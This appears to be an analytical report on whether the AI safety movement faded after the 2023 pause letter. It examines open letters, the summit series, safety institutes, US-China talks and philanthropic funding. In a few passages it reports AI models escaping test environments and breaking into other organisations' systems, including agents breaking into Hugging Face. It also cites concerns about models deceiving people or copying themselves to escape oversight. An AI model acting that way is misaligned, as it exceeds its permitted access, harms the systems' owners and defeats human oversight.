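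The risk of signing also varies. A professor risks little by asking for regulation, but an employee who criticises an employer may lose a job. Six of the 13 people behind "Right to Warn" stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. "Pacing the Frontier" looked safer to sign, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). An employee of either company might even sign to please the boss. Yet 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on launch day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may have worried about future employers, and others may just dislike publicity. All of them risked less than Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September with a public warning.

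The 71,390 signatures on the superintelligence statement aren't comparable with the 1,386 on "Pacing the Frontier", because anyone could sign the first and only employees of AI companies could sign the second. Neither figure shows how many people read the text and declined to sign. A survey is better in this respect because it also records those who disagree, though worried researchers may be more likely to answer it. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

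### What the pause letter's signatories expected

As students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They wrote their paper for a course, and it was not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. People without time for an interview could fill in a form, which included 1-to-5 ratings of whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

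"Almost none" of these people signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. It is less clear whether they wanted one. Many sympathised with the idea, and Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to step back and let everybody breathe. James Koppel, a software researcher, went further than the letter and thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. But Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

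They signed anyway because they all thought AI was developing too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some were addressing the public and others governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Reiner hoped to give companies "some cover" for being cautious, meaning they could slow down without seeming to have fallen behind. The signers talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power than about an apocalypse, which most of them did not expect.

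The sample is small, heavy with academics, and limited to people who agreed to talk to two students. It covers early signatories, many of whom the institute had invited, so it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later on the website. The interviews also took place about a month after publication, when no lab had paused, and people tend to remember having expected what happened.

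Even so, few of the signatories interviewed had hoped for a pause, which weakens the common explanation that the movement declined because signatories gave up when they didn't get one. The interviews also confirm that people outside the safety movement signed the letter.

### Did the demands become weaker?

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published its statement two months after the pause letter. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement called for no specific action, which is probably why the heads of the leading AI companies could sign it. It was a much weaker demand than the pause letter but a stronger admission, because executives building the technology now agreed in public that it might kill everyone.

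"Right to Warn" changed the subject from AI systems to the people who work on them. Its authors argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They asked companies to accept four principles, which Engadget listed:

- no retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns
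- an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public
- a culture of open criticism
- no agreements that forbid staff to disparage the company or disclose risks

These requests were more modest than a pause, but more precise. An outsider can check an employment contract for a gagging clause by reading it, but nobody can easily check whether a company is treating the risk of extinction as a priority.

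The Statement on Superintelligence asked for more than the pause letter did. It proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would have no end date and would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. It is less clear whom this ban would stop than whom the pause would have stopped. The pause letter used an existing model, GPT-4, as its benchmark, but nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. A company could therefore keep building larger models and maintain that none of them qualified. The statement also didn't specify how broad the scientific consensus would have to be.

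The Pro-Human AI Declaration repeats the prohibition almost word for word and adds 32 other principles under five headings. Some belong to the safety movement's usual agenda, such as off-switches and independent review of systems that people may not be able to control. Others concern monopolies, chatbots that exploit children, and privacy. A few are severe, including criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Because the list is so long, an endorsement is weaker evidence of support for any one principle. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, endorsed the declaration but added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

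*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the mildest of the three most recent letters about the speed of AI development. The employees who signed it were worried about AI systems that do AI research, because each improved system could help build the next one faster than people can follow. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field down deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) explained that such tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

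The employees' letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, blurred this by presenting the letter as a request to slow development. OpenAI's endorsement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, places the need "at some point" in the future. The 2023 pause letter had called for a pause within weeks that outsiders could verify, but the people behind it had no means of verifying one, which is what the employees were asking for.

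Scientists made tougher demands again that autumn. In September, more than 100 experts called for independent oversight of the leading AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). On 13 October, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded to incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. They wanted developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and blamed the incidents mainly on engineering failures.

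The range of demands seems to have widened as more kinds of people began making them, but the demands did not weaken steadily. The Future of Life Institute organised both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, and its request grew from a six-month pause to an indefinite ban. The company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for much less, but they were a different group, and few of them had publicly asked for anything similar in 2023. Comparing their letter with the pause letter means comparing insiders with outsiders, so it does not show that the movement has softened.

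### Who joined

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a cause that had passed from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres to the co-founders and chief scientists of AI companies. This is roughly right, but Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei had already signed the extinction statement in May 2023. The change in 2026 was that more than a thousand of their employees signed as well, and that the request was for something governments could do. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories.

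Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Jasmine Wang, who helped to lead a safety programme at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", and that 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter that made it popular. OpenAI's role in the wording could be absorption or co-optation, and the origin of the term fits either reading.

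OpenAI dismissed Wang and her two co-authors at the beginning of October 2026. In an open letter, they said the way they were dismissed had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. But the dispute, like "Right to Warn" about two years earlier, is about how freely a company's staff can talk, and a company's willingness to endorse a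 letter about pacing evidently doesn't settle that.

Outside the companies, the coalition extended well beyond scientists. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, among the signatories of the superintelligence statement. Groups with their own members joined five months later, with the Pro-Human AI declaration. Hardin (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, described faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive organisations. Particle.news' *Broad Coalition Unveils 'Pro‑Human AI' Declaration Calling for Human Control* counted more than 40 organisations at the launch, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

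Unlike a list of professors, unions and churches have members they can call on. They also have their own reasons for joining. An actor, for example, may fear being replaced by a digital double and never think about extinction. Like the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, people can agree on a text without agreeing about the danger, and the coalition could split if a government granted only part of what the declaration asks for.

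Some of the earliest signatories also endorsed the declaration in 2026, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the pause letter. So did Vardi, despite having disagreed with most of the pause letter, and Daron Acemoglu, the economist whom Tyler Cowen had cited in 2024 as evidence that the movement was losing its thinkers. By endorsing the declaration, Acemoglu backed a ban on superintelligence. These endorsements are evidence against the idea that interest simply waned, but only among a few famous people whom organisers repeatedly invite to sign. Lesser-known signatories of the 2023 letter could have lost interest without any record of it.

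### Are letters worth anything?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to "Pacing the Frontier" by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." Several signatories ran companies or their research departments, and signing required none of the sacrifices that stopping would have. Other critics quoted by The Next Web suspected that the large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller rivals, though nobody has proved this. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait while American labs slowed down.

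People and companies can also support letters that point in opposite directions. The previous week, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had backed a letter in favour of openly released models, which anyone can download and adapt. Anthropic did not sign it, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

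Defenders of the letters can answer that their purpose is to create common knowledge. That phrase appears in both the superintelligence statement and the comment that John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added to his signature. Each company might be willing to slow down if its rivals did, but keep quiet and keep racing because it believes the others would race ahead. If senior people at all of the companies sign the same text, each company learns that the others are at least willing to talk, and knows that they have learned the same about it. This makes negotiation easier, even though nobody has promised anything. Catalini's question still needs an answer because the companies' Chinese competitors did not sign, and it is one reason the employees asked for an international effort.

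This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the letters hard to test. Few early signatories of the pause letter expected a pause, and the employees of 2026 did not request one. If a letter is only meant to change what people believe about each other, its supporters can call it a success whatever the companies do next. A fairer test is whether the government or company that received a specific request granted it. The July letter was addressed to Washington. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that by December Washington had reached a voluntary accord with AI companies but passed no new laws.

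Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks, The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. There is little reason to credit the letter, because the delay came four months later, after several security incidents, and Amodei said it was needed to improve safeguards. The delay does lend some support to Sinofsky, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for an international agreement.

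## What summit attendance measures

Several of the letters called on governments to act. Governments' most visible joint action was a series of summits, beginning with Britain's at Bletchley Park in November 2023, about seven months after the pause letter. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland is preparing the next one. In 2024 commentators treated the thin attendance at Seoul as a sign that the AI safety movement was fading. They were assuming that attendance rises and falls with governments' concern about safety.

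| Summit | Format and attendance | Signatories of the final text | Notable refusals | Catastrophic risk in the text | Commitments that can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Closed, in person; a hundred or so guests | 28 countries and the EU | None | Central | British and American safety institutes; an expert report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders online, ministers in person; fewer guests | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China | Specific, alongside innovation and inclusivity | 16 companies to publish safety frameworks by the next summit |
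| Paris, February 2025 | In person; more than 1,000 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Almost absent | A reporting framework for AI developers |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Open to the public; about 300,000 | 91 countries and organisations | None | Almost absent | None on catastrophic risk |

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had hoped the Bletchley Park summit would slow AI down. By that standard it failed, because no government agreed to slow anything. But the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including China's, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a marked shift in policy circles, which had mostly discussed AI ethics until then. The signatories also called on developers to submit their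 most advanced models for safety testing, but gave nobody the power to make them do so.

### Why Seoul was small

The organisers of the Seoul summit had always billed it as a "mini summit" between Bletchley and the next full gathering in Paris, according to *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah three weeks before the meeting. Heads of government would meet online on the first day, and technology ministers in Seoul on the second.

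The format doesn't fully explain the low attendance. Reuters also wrote that the organisers had promoted an event comparable to Bletchley, and that far fewer leaders and ministers were expected. The EU's three chief technology regulators were not attending. Brazil was undecided because of a clash with a G20 meeting, Geoffrey Hinton had an injury that made flying difficult, and Mozilla was concentrating on the Paris summit. Nobody cited a loss of interest, though officials seldom admit to one. Lower interest probably did account for some of the shortfall, since policymakers' attention had moved towards market concentration, copyright and the electricity that data centres use.

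The absentees' later actions are more informative. Canada and the Netherlands had both told Reuters that they would not attend, so a headcount would have classed them as dropouts, yet both are among the 27 countries behind the ministers' closing statement. Canada also announced its own safety institute.

The ministers' statement was more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. It singled out models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

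Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to:

- assess the severe risks of its most advanced models before and during training, and before release
- set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable unless it reduced them
- explain how it would keep its models below the thresholds
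- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework covering all this by the summit in France

The fourth promise is a conditional pause. It resembles what Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science* that same week, except that they wanted governments to be able to halt development, while the Seoul text leaves the decision to the company. The companies choose their own thresholds too, and face no penalty for ignoring them. The authors of the pause letter had wanted shared protocols and outside auditors, so they got a weaker version of one of their requests. Still, anybody could check in February 2025 whether a given company had published a framework. (How well the companies kept their promises is a matter of company practice and comes later.)

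CSIS concluded that Seoul had kept up the momentum of the first summit, at Bletchley. It accepted that attendance was down and news coverage somewhat lower, but considered this natural for a mini summit. It also saw some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda had diluted what made Bletchley distinctive. Yet Seoul, the smallest gathering since Bletchley, produced the most precise safety commitments of the series. Chris Stokel-Walker of Fast Company Middle East could fairly reply that promises by companies are no substitute for the treaty he was writing about. Still, the commitments are a reason not to infer from low attendance that the movement is dying.

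### Why New Delhi was large

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and French officials had told CSIS in advance that safety would be one of five topics. The Paris statement praised the safety work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' commitments, but it was mostly about access, sustainability and the public interest.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement. JD Vance, the American vice-president, mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech and warned against heavy regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A list of signatories does not show that the two governments objected for different reasons.

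A year later in New Delhi, the Indian government opened the summit to the public. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts attendance at 300,000, many of them young engineers, and describes the event as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. A senior Indian official told them that the openness was a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Much of the discussion was about "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI on its own terms, and American officials promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models.

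Attendance at the summits grew about three-thousandfold between Bletchley and New Delhi, but this doesn't show that interest in safety grew as much. Over the same period, the organisers dropped "safety" from the summit's title, and governments shifted their attention from preventing disasters to spreading AI and using it for economic development. The Delhi Declaration calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of trust and economic benefit, but that phrase could equally describe the ordinary security and reliability expected of a bank's payment system.

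The signatures were just as poor a guide. The usual count is 86 countries, while Brookings gives 91 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and every member of the G7. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration is about voluntary, non-binding cooperation. A text that requires little of its signatories can attract very broad support, as the one-sentence statement on extinction did in 2023. But a long list of signatories doesn't prove that a text is empty, since the Bletchley declaration had both broad support and concern about catastrophe.

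Brookings attributes the change of emphasis partly to the many countries that fear being shut out of AI, either by cost or by systems that don't suit them. Most of them had not been at Bletchley, so their priorities are not evidence that any government became less worried about safety. Safety specialists also came to New Delhi. They held sessions on testing, including how models were becoming too capable for the available benchmarks, and Yoshua Bengio presented an international report on AI risks. But Britain, the United States and the other early participants accepted the new agenda too, and campaigners who want limits on AI development now have a less useful forum than they had in 2023.

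Turnout depends mainly on the format, the host's aims and how many people the host lets in. Comparing turnout can give some indication of interest when two events are nearly alike, such as two closed meetings of ministers with the same invitation list, but no two summits in this series have been that similar. Even at such meetings, an absent minister may send a deputy or sign the text later.

The intervals between the summits are a slightly better sign. According to Daily Sabah, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak promised that governments would meet every six months to keep up with the technology. Only the Seoul summit was held on that schedule. The next two gaps were about nine and twelve months, and the one after that will be sixteen, although AI development has not slowed. Governments seem to feel less urgency than Sunak did, though an event for hundreds of thousands of people also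 takes longer to organise than one for a hundred.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge and set aside nearly six million francs. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The summits have become a regular event with hosts named through 2028, whatever their connection with the cause that started them.

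### The institutes and the safety report

The summits' most lasting results are the AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced others, and the European Commission planned to give the same job to its AI Office. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to have the institutes work together as a network.

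In 2025, the British and American AI safety institutes and their international network dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, three days after the Paris summit closed. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. At the end of the year, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

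The British institute's work changed less than its name. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This disappointed people who work on AI ethics more than it did the safety movement, whose concerns the institute still covered. In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. This suggests that the government was still concerned about losing control of AI.

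The American case is more mixed. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name, he said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His department told the renamed centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks, meaning cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. This was real testing, though it also served a trade rivalry. But the centre has kept up the foreign contacts that began in Seoul, and Brookings found it still active in the network in March 2026. At New Delhi, American officials promoted its new work on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

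The renamings are therefore weak evidence of decline. The two governments dropped the movement's language but kept a good part of the work, which is the reverse of ordinary co-optation. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model, though this was also true under the old names.

The expert report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has also survived, and Bengio leads it. An interim version came out for Seoul, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and another edition before New Delhi. Brookings describes the latest edition as concrete about how to test models and reduce their risks, and open about immature benchmarks and gaps in the evidence. It covers "if-then" commitments like those made in Seoul, under which a developer promises particular precautions if a model has a particular dangerous ability. Governments don't have to follow the report,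 but Bengio, who signed the pause letter, now sets out the evidence on catastrophic risk for them at their request, which nobody did in 2022.

### The United Nations

The United Nations General Assembly has created a second forum alongside the summits, a 40-member scientific panel whose members it approved in February 2026 over American objections. The panel is to summarise the evidence on AI every year without prescribing policy, much as Bengio's report does, but it answers to a much larger group of states.

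The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva that July. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported several thousand participants from more than 170 countries. Speaking for about forty of those countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. These concerns are closer to those of AI ethicists than to the fear of losing control over AI, so the large attendance again does not measure interest in catastrophic risk.

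Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic raised that fear at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The setting was significant because the council can pass binding resolutions, but the two men were there to brief it, and a briefing does not bind any state.

### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China could matter more than any of this, because most of the companies able to build the most advanced systems are in those two countries. The gap between what governments have announced and what they have agreed to is also wider in these talks than anywhere else in AI diplomacy.

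Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of a new AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments said in writing that they would continue the dialogue in November and establish a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official versions, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the American version uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese version uses "AI", even though the White House had said that the two leaders agreed on Donald Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

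Neither promise requires a company to test a model or slow down. Trump ruled out slowing down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology while it was ahead.

An incident channel could still be useful if it works. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo gave the example of an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to run the channel, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. Chris McGuire, a former National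 Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Expectations rose before the next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

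The leaders of APEC's 21 economies adopted a general "Shenzhen Outlook" and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Xi called for closer cooperation on AI. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it, and great-power politics overshadowed the subject, according to the Associated Press in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration repeating Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. Sputnik's summary of the declaration also covers UN reform, energy and the International Criminal Court, but does not mention AI.

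The larger claims came after the talks ended. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent gave one example in a television interview, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should never take major military action autonomously (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

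*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives Bessent some support. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. But Xi was expressing a hope, and he had said much the same in Washington two months earlier. A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. Bessent's version, which so far rests on his word, would cover far more weapons.

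Trump's announcement is still a change for a president who had spent the autumn rejecting limits on AI, and it is hard to attribute to pressure from a movement that had died two years before. The summer's security incidents may have done more to prompt it than any campaigner did. The two governments scheduled the second round of their dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Triolo's list provides a way to judge the results: whether either country makes its companies report incidents, whether the two agree on a threshold, and whether anyone is employed to answer the call.

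## Money and people

Donating to a cause or working for it takes more commitment than signing a letter or attending a summit, so money and staff are better evidence of whether a movement's own members have lost interest. Both have grown since 2022. According to the most detailed public headcount, the number of people working full-time on AI safety more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. Donations will probably be about three times as high in 2026 as in 2025. However, some of that money has only been pledged, and the AI industry has also grown very fast.

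### Who pays

Philanthropists pay for most of the safety work outside companies and governments. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Other organisations raise money from other sources and pass it on. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants, many to individual researchers, until it closed in 2026.

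In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The institute's Alignment Project has since grown to more than £27 million, though not all of that is government money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds among the project's backers.

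AI companies mostly pay for safety research by employing their own teams, and outsiders have to guess the cost. One estimate, from when Anthropic had 164 employees, was about $32 million a year across four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It was based on the likely size of their safety teams multiplied by typical salaries, then doubled to cover other expenses. The figure must be far too low for 2026.

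The companies' joint funding for outsiders has been small. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported more than $5 million for 11 projects. But the fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

### Why the totals differ

Funders often give money to other funders, so adding up their totals counts some of it twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. It also contributed $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024.

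The definition of safety research matters even more. One estimate of what universities spend on this research ranges almost 300-fold, from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low figure covers only academics close to effective altruism, and the high one also includes others whose work bears on the same problems.

A single gift can also distort a trend. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, more than all the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. Including it makes funding appear to collapse in 2022. But the institute did not spend the money all at once, and its listed grants for 2025 total $7.08 million.

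Public grant databases lag behind grant decisions. For 2025, Manifund found $324 million in Coefficient Giving's database under its main AI fund, and $409 million after adding a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own figure for its AI safety work that year is $351 million. For 2026, the database showed only $241 million under the main fund by mid-October, so someone relying on it might have reported a fall while commitments were rising steeply. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) illustrates this risk. It described a steady decline in effective-altruist grantmaking since 2022, but after updating the data, its author no longer endorsed some of the post's observations.

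### Funding since 2022

The table lists each funder's figures separately because they measure different things. It leaves out election spending. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | $32M | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | AI safety grants, February to August 2022 |
| Coefficient Giving | – | $46M | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected | AI safety grants in 2023; commitments from 2024 |
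| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $33M | $41M | $35M | $64M | Mostly recommended grants, all causes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5–6M | $5–6M | $5–6M | $1.2M | $0.7M | Recorded grants, all causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | $0 | Over $130M promised | Grants for "AI resilience" |
| British government | – | £100M | – | Over £27M | – | Announced funding in 2023; the Alignment Project, including partners' money, from 2025 |

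The FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety roughly 70 per cent as much in about half a year as Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. The movement lost this donor, one of its largest, when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and many grantees had to return recent donations. It was the worst financial shock in the movement's history. Four months later, public attention reached a high point with the pause letter, which Tyler Cowen considered the movement's peak.

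Coefficient Giving's spending has risen most. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The main stated reason was that powerful AI might arrive within a few years. The 2023 figure comes from a narrower count of AI safety grants, so part of the rise from 2023 to 2024 may reflect the change in definition.

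Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The organisations will spend much of this money after 2026, so actual work will grow more slowly than commitments.

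Figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund need similar care. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warns that some recommendations might never become grants, and in October 2026 the fund withdrew one after objecting to the recipient's public statements. The fund also supports causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the recommended organisations by cause and put AI's share at 86 per cent, or about $29 million.

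The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which looks like the clearest case of decline in the table, stepped back partly because AI safety now had other funders. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them explained that few others were making grants in the field when the fund began in 2017, and that several larger programmes now did. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable, and their host organisation faced legal difficulties over grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics. Some of them planned to continue making grants elsewhere, and a new Transformative AI Fund has taken over much of the old fund's area.

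That is the managers' own account, and they might have been embarrassed to admit a shortage of money or effort. But other evidence supports them on the number of small grants. The fund made 100 to 200 a year at its busiest. Manifund counted 1,276 grants by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, worth $9.15 million in total and nearly all made in 2026. The money for newcomers had moved to another organisation and grown.

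The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the widest gap between promises and payments. In August, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that the foundation had already made $130 million in grants. By November, the bulletin's compiler had corrected this to say that the foundation had been "working to finalize" the grants in June. The foundation had still not published a list of recipients. Its "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people, so only part of the money would go to AI safety as the movement understands it.

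Manifund also cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy, according to which the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation's target of $1 billion in a year refers to signed agreements, so it could meet the target with much of the money still unpaid. A new grantmaker needs time to hire people, so the gap doesn't imply bad faith, but it is too early to count the pledge as support that the movement has received.

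### Compared with the industry

Manifund's figures for individual funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain. It includes $200 million from Longview and the compiler's estimate of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. In August the compiler had expected $350 million from Longview, after doubling the first-half figure on Longview's website. The totals also count some money twice.

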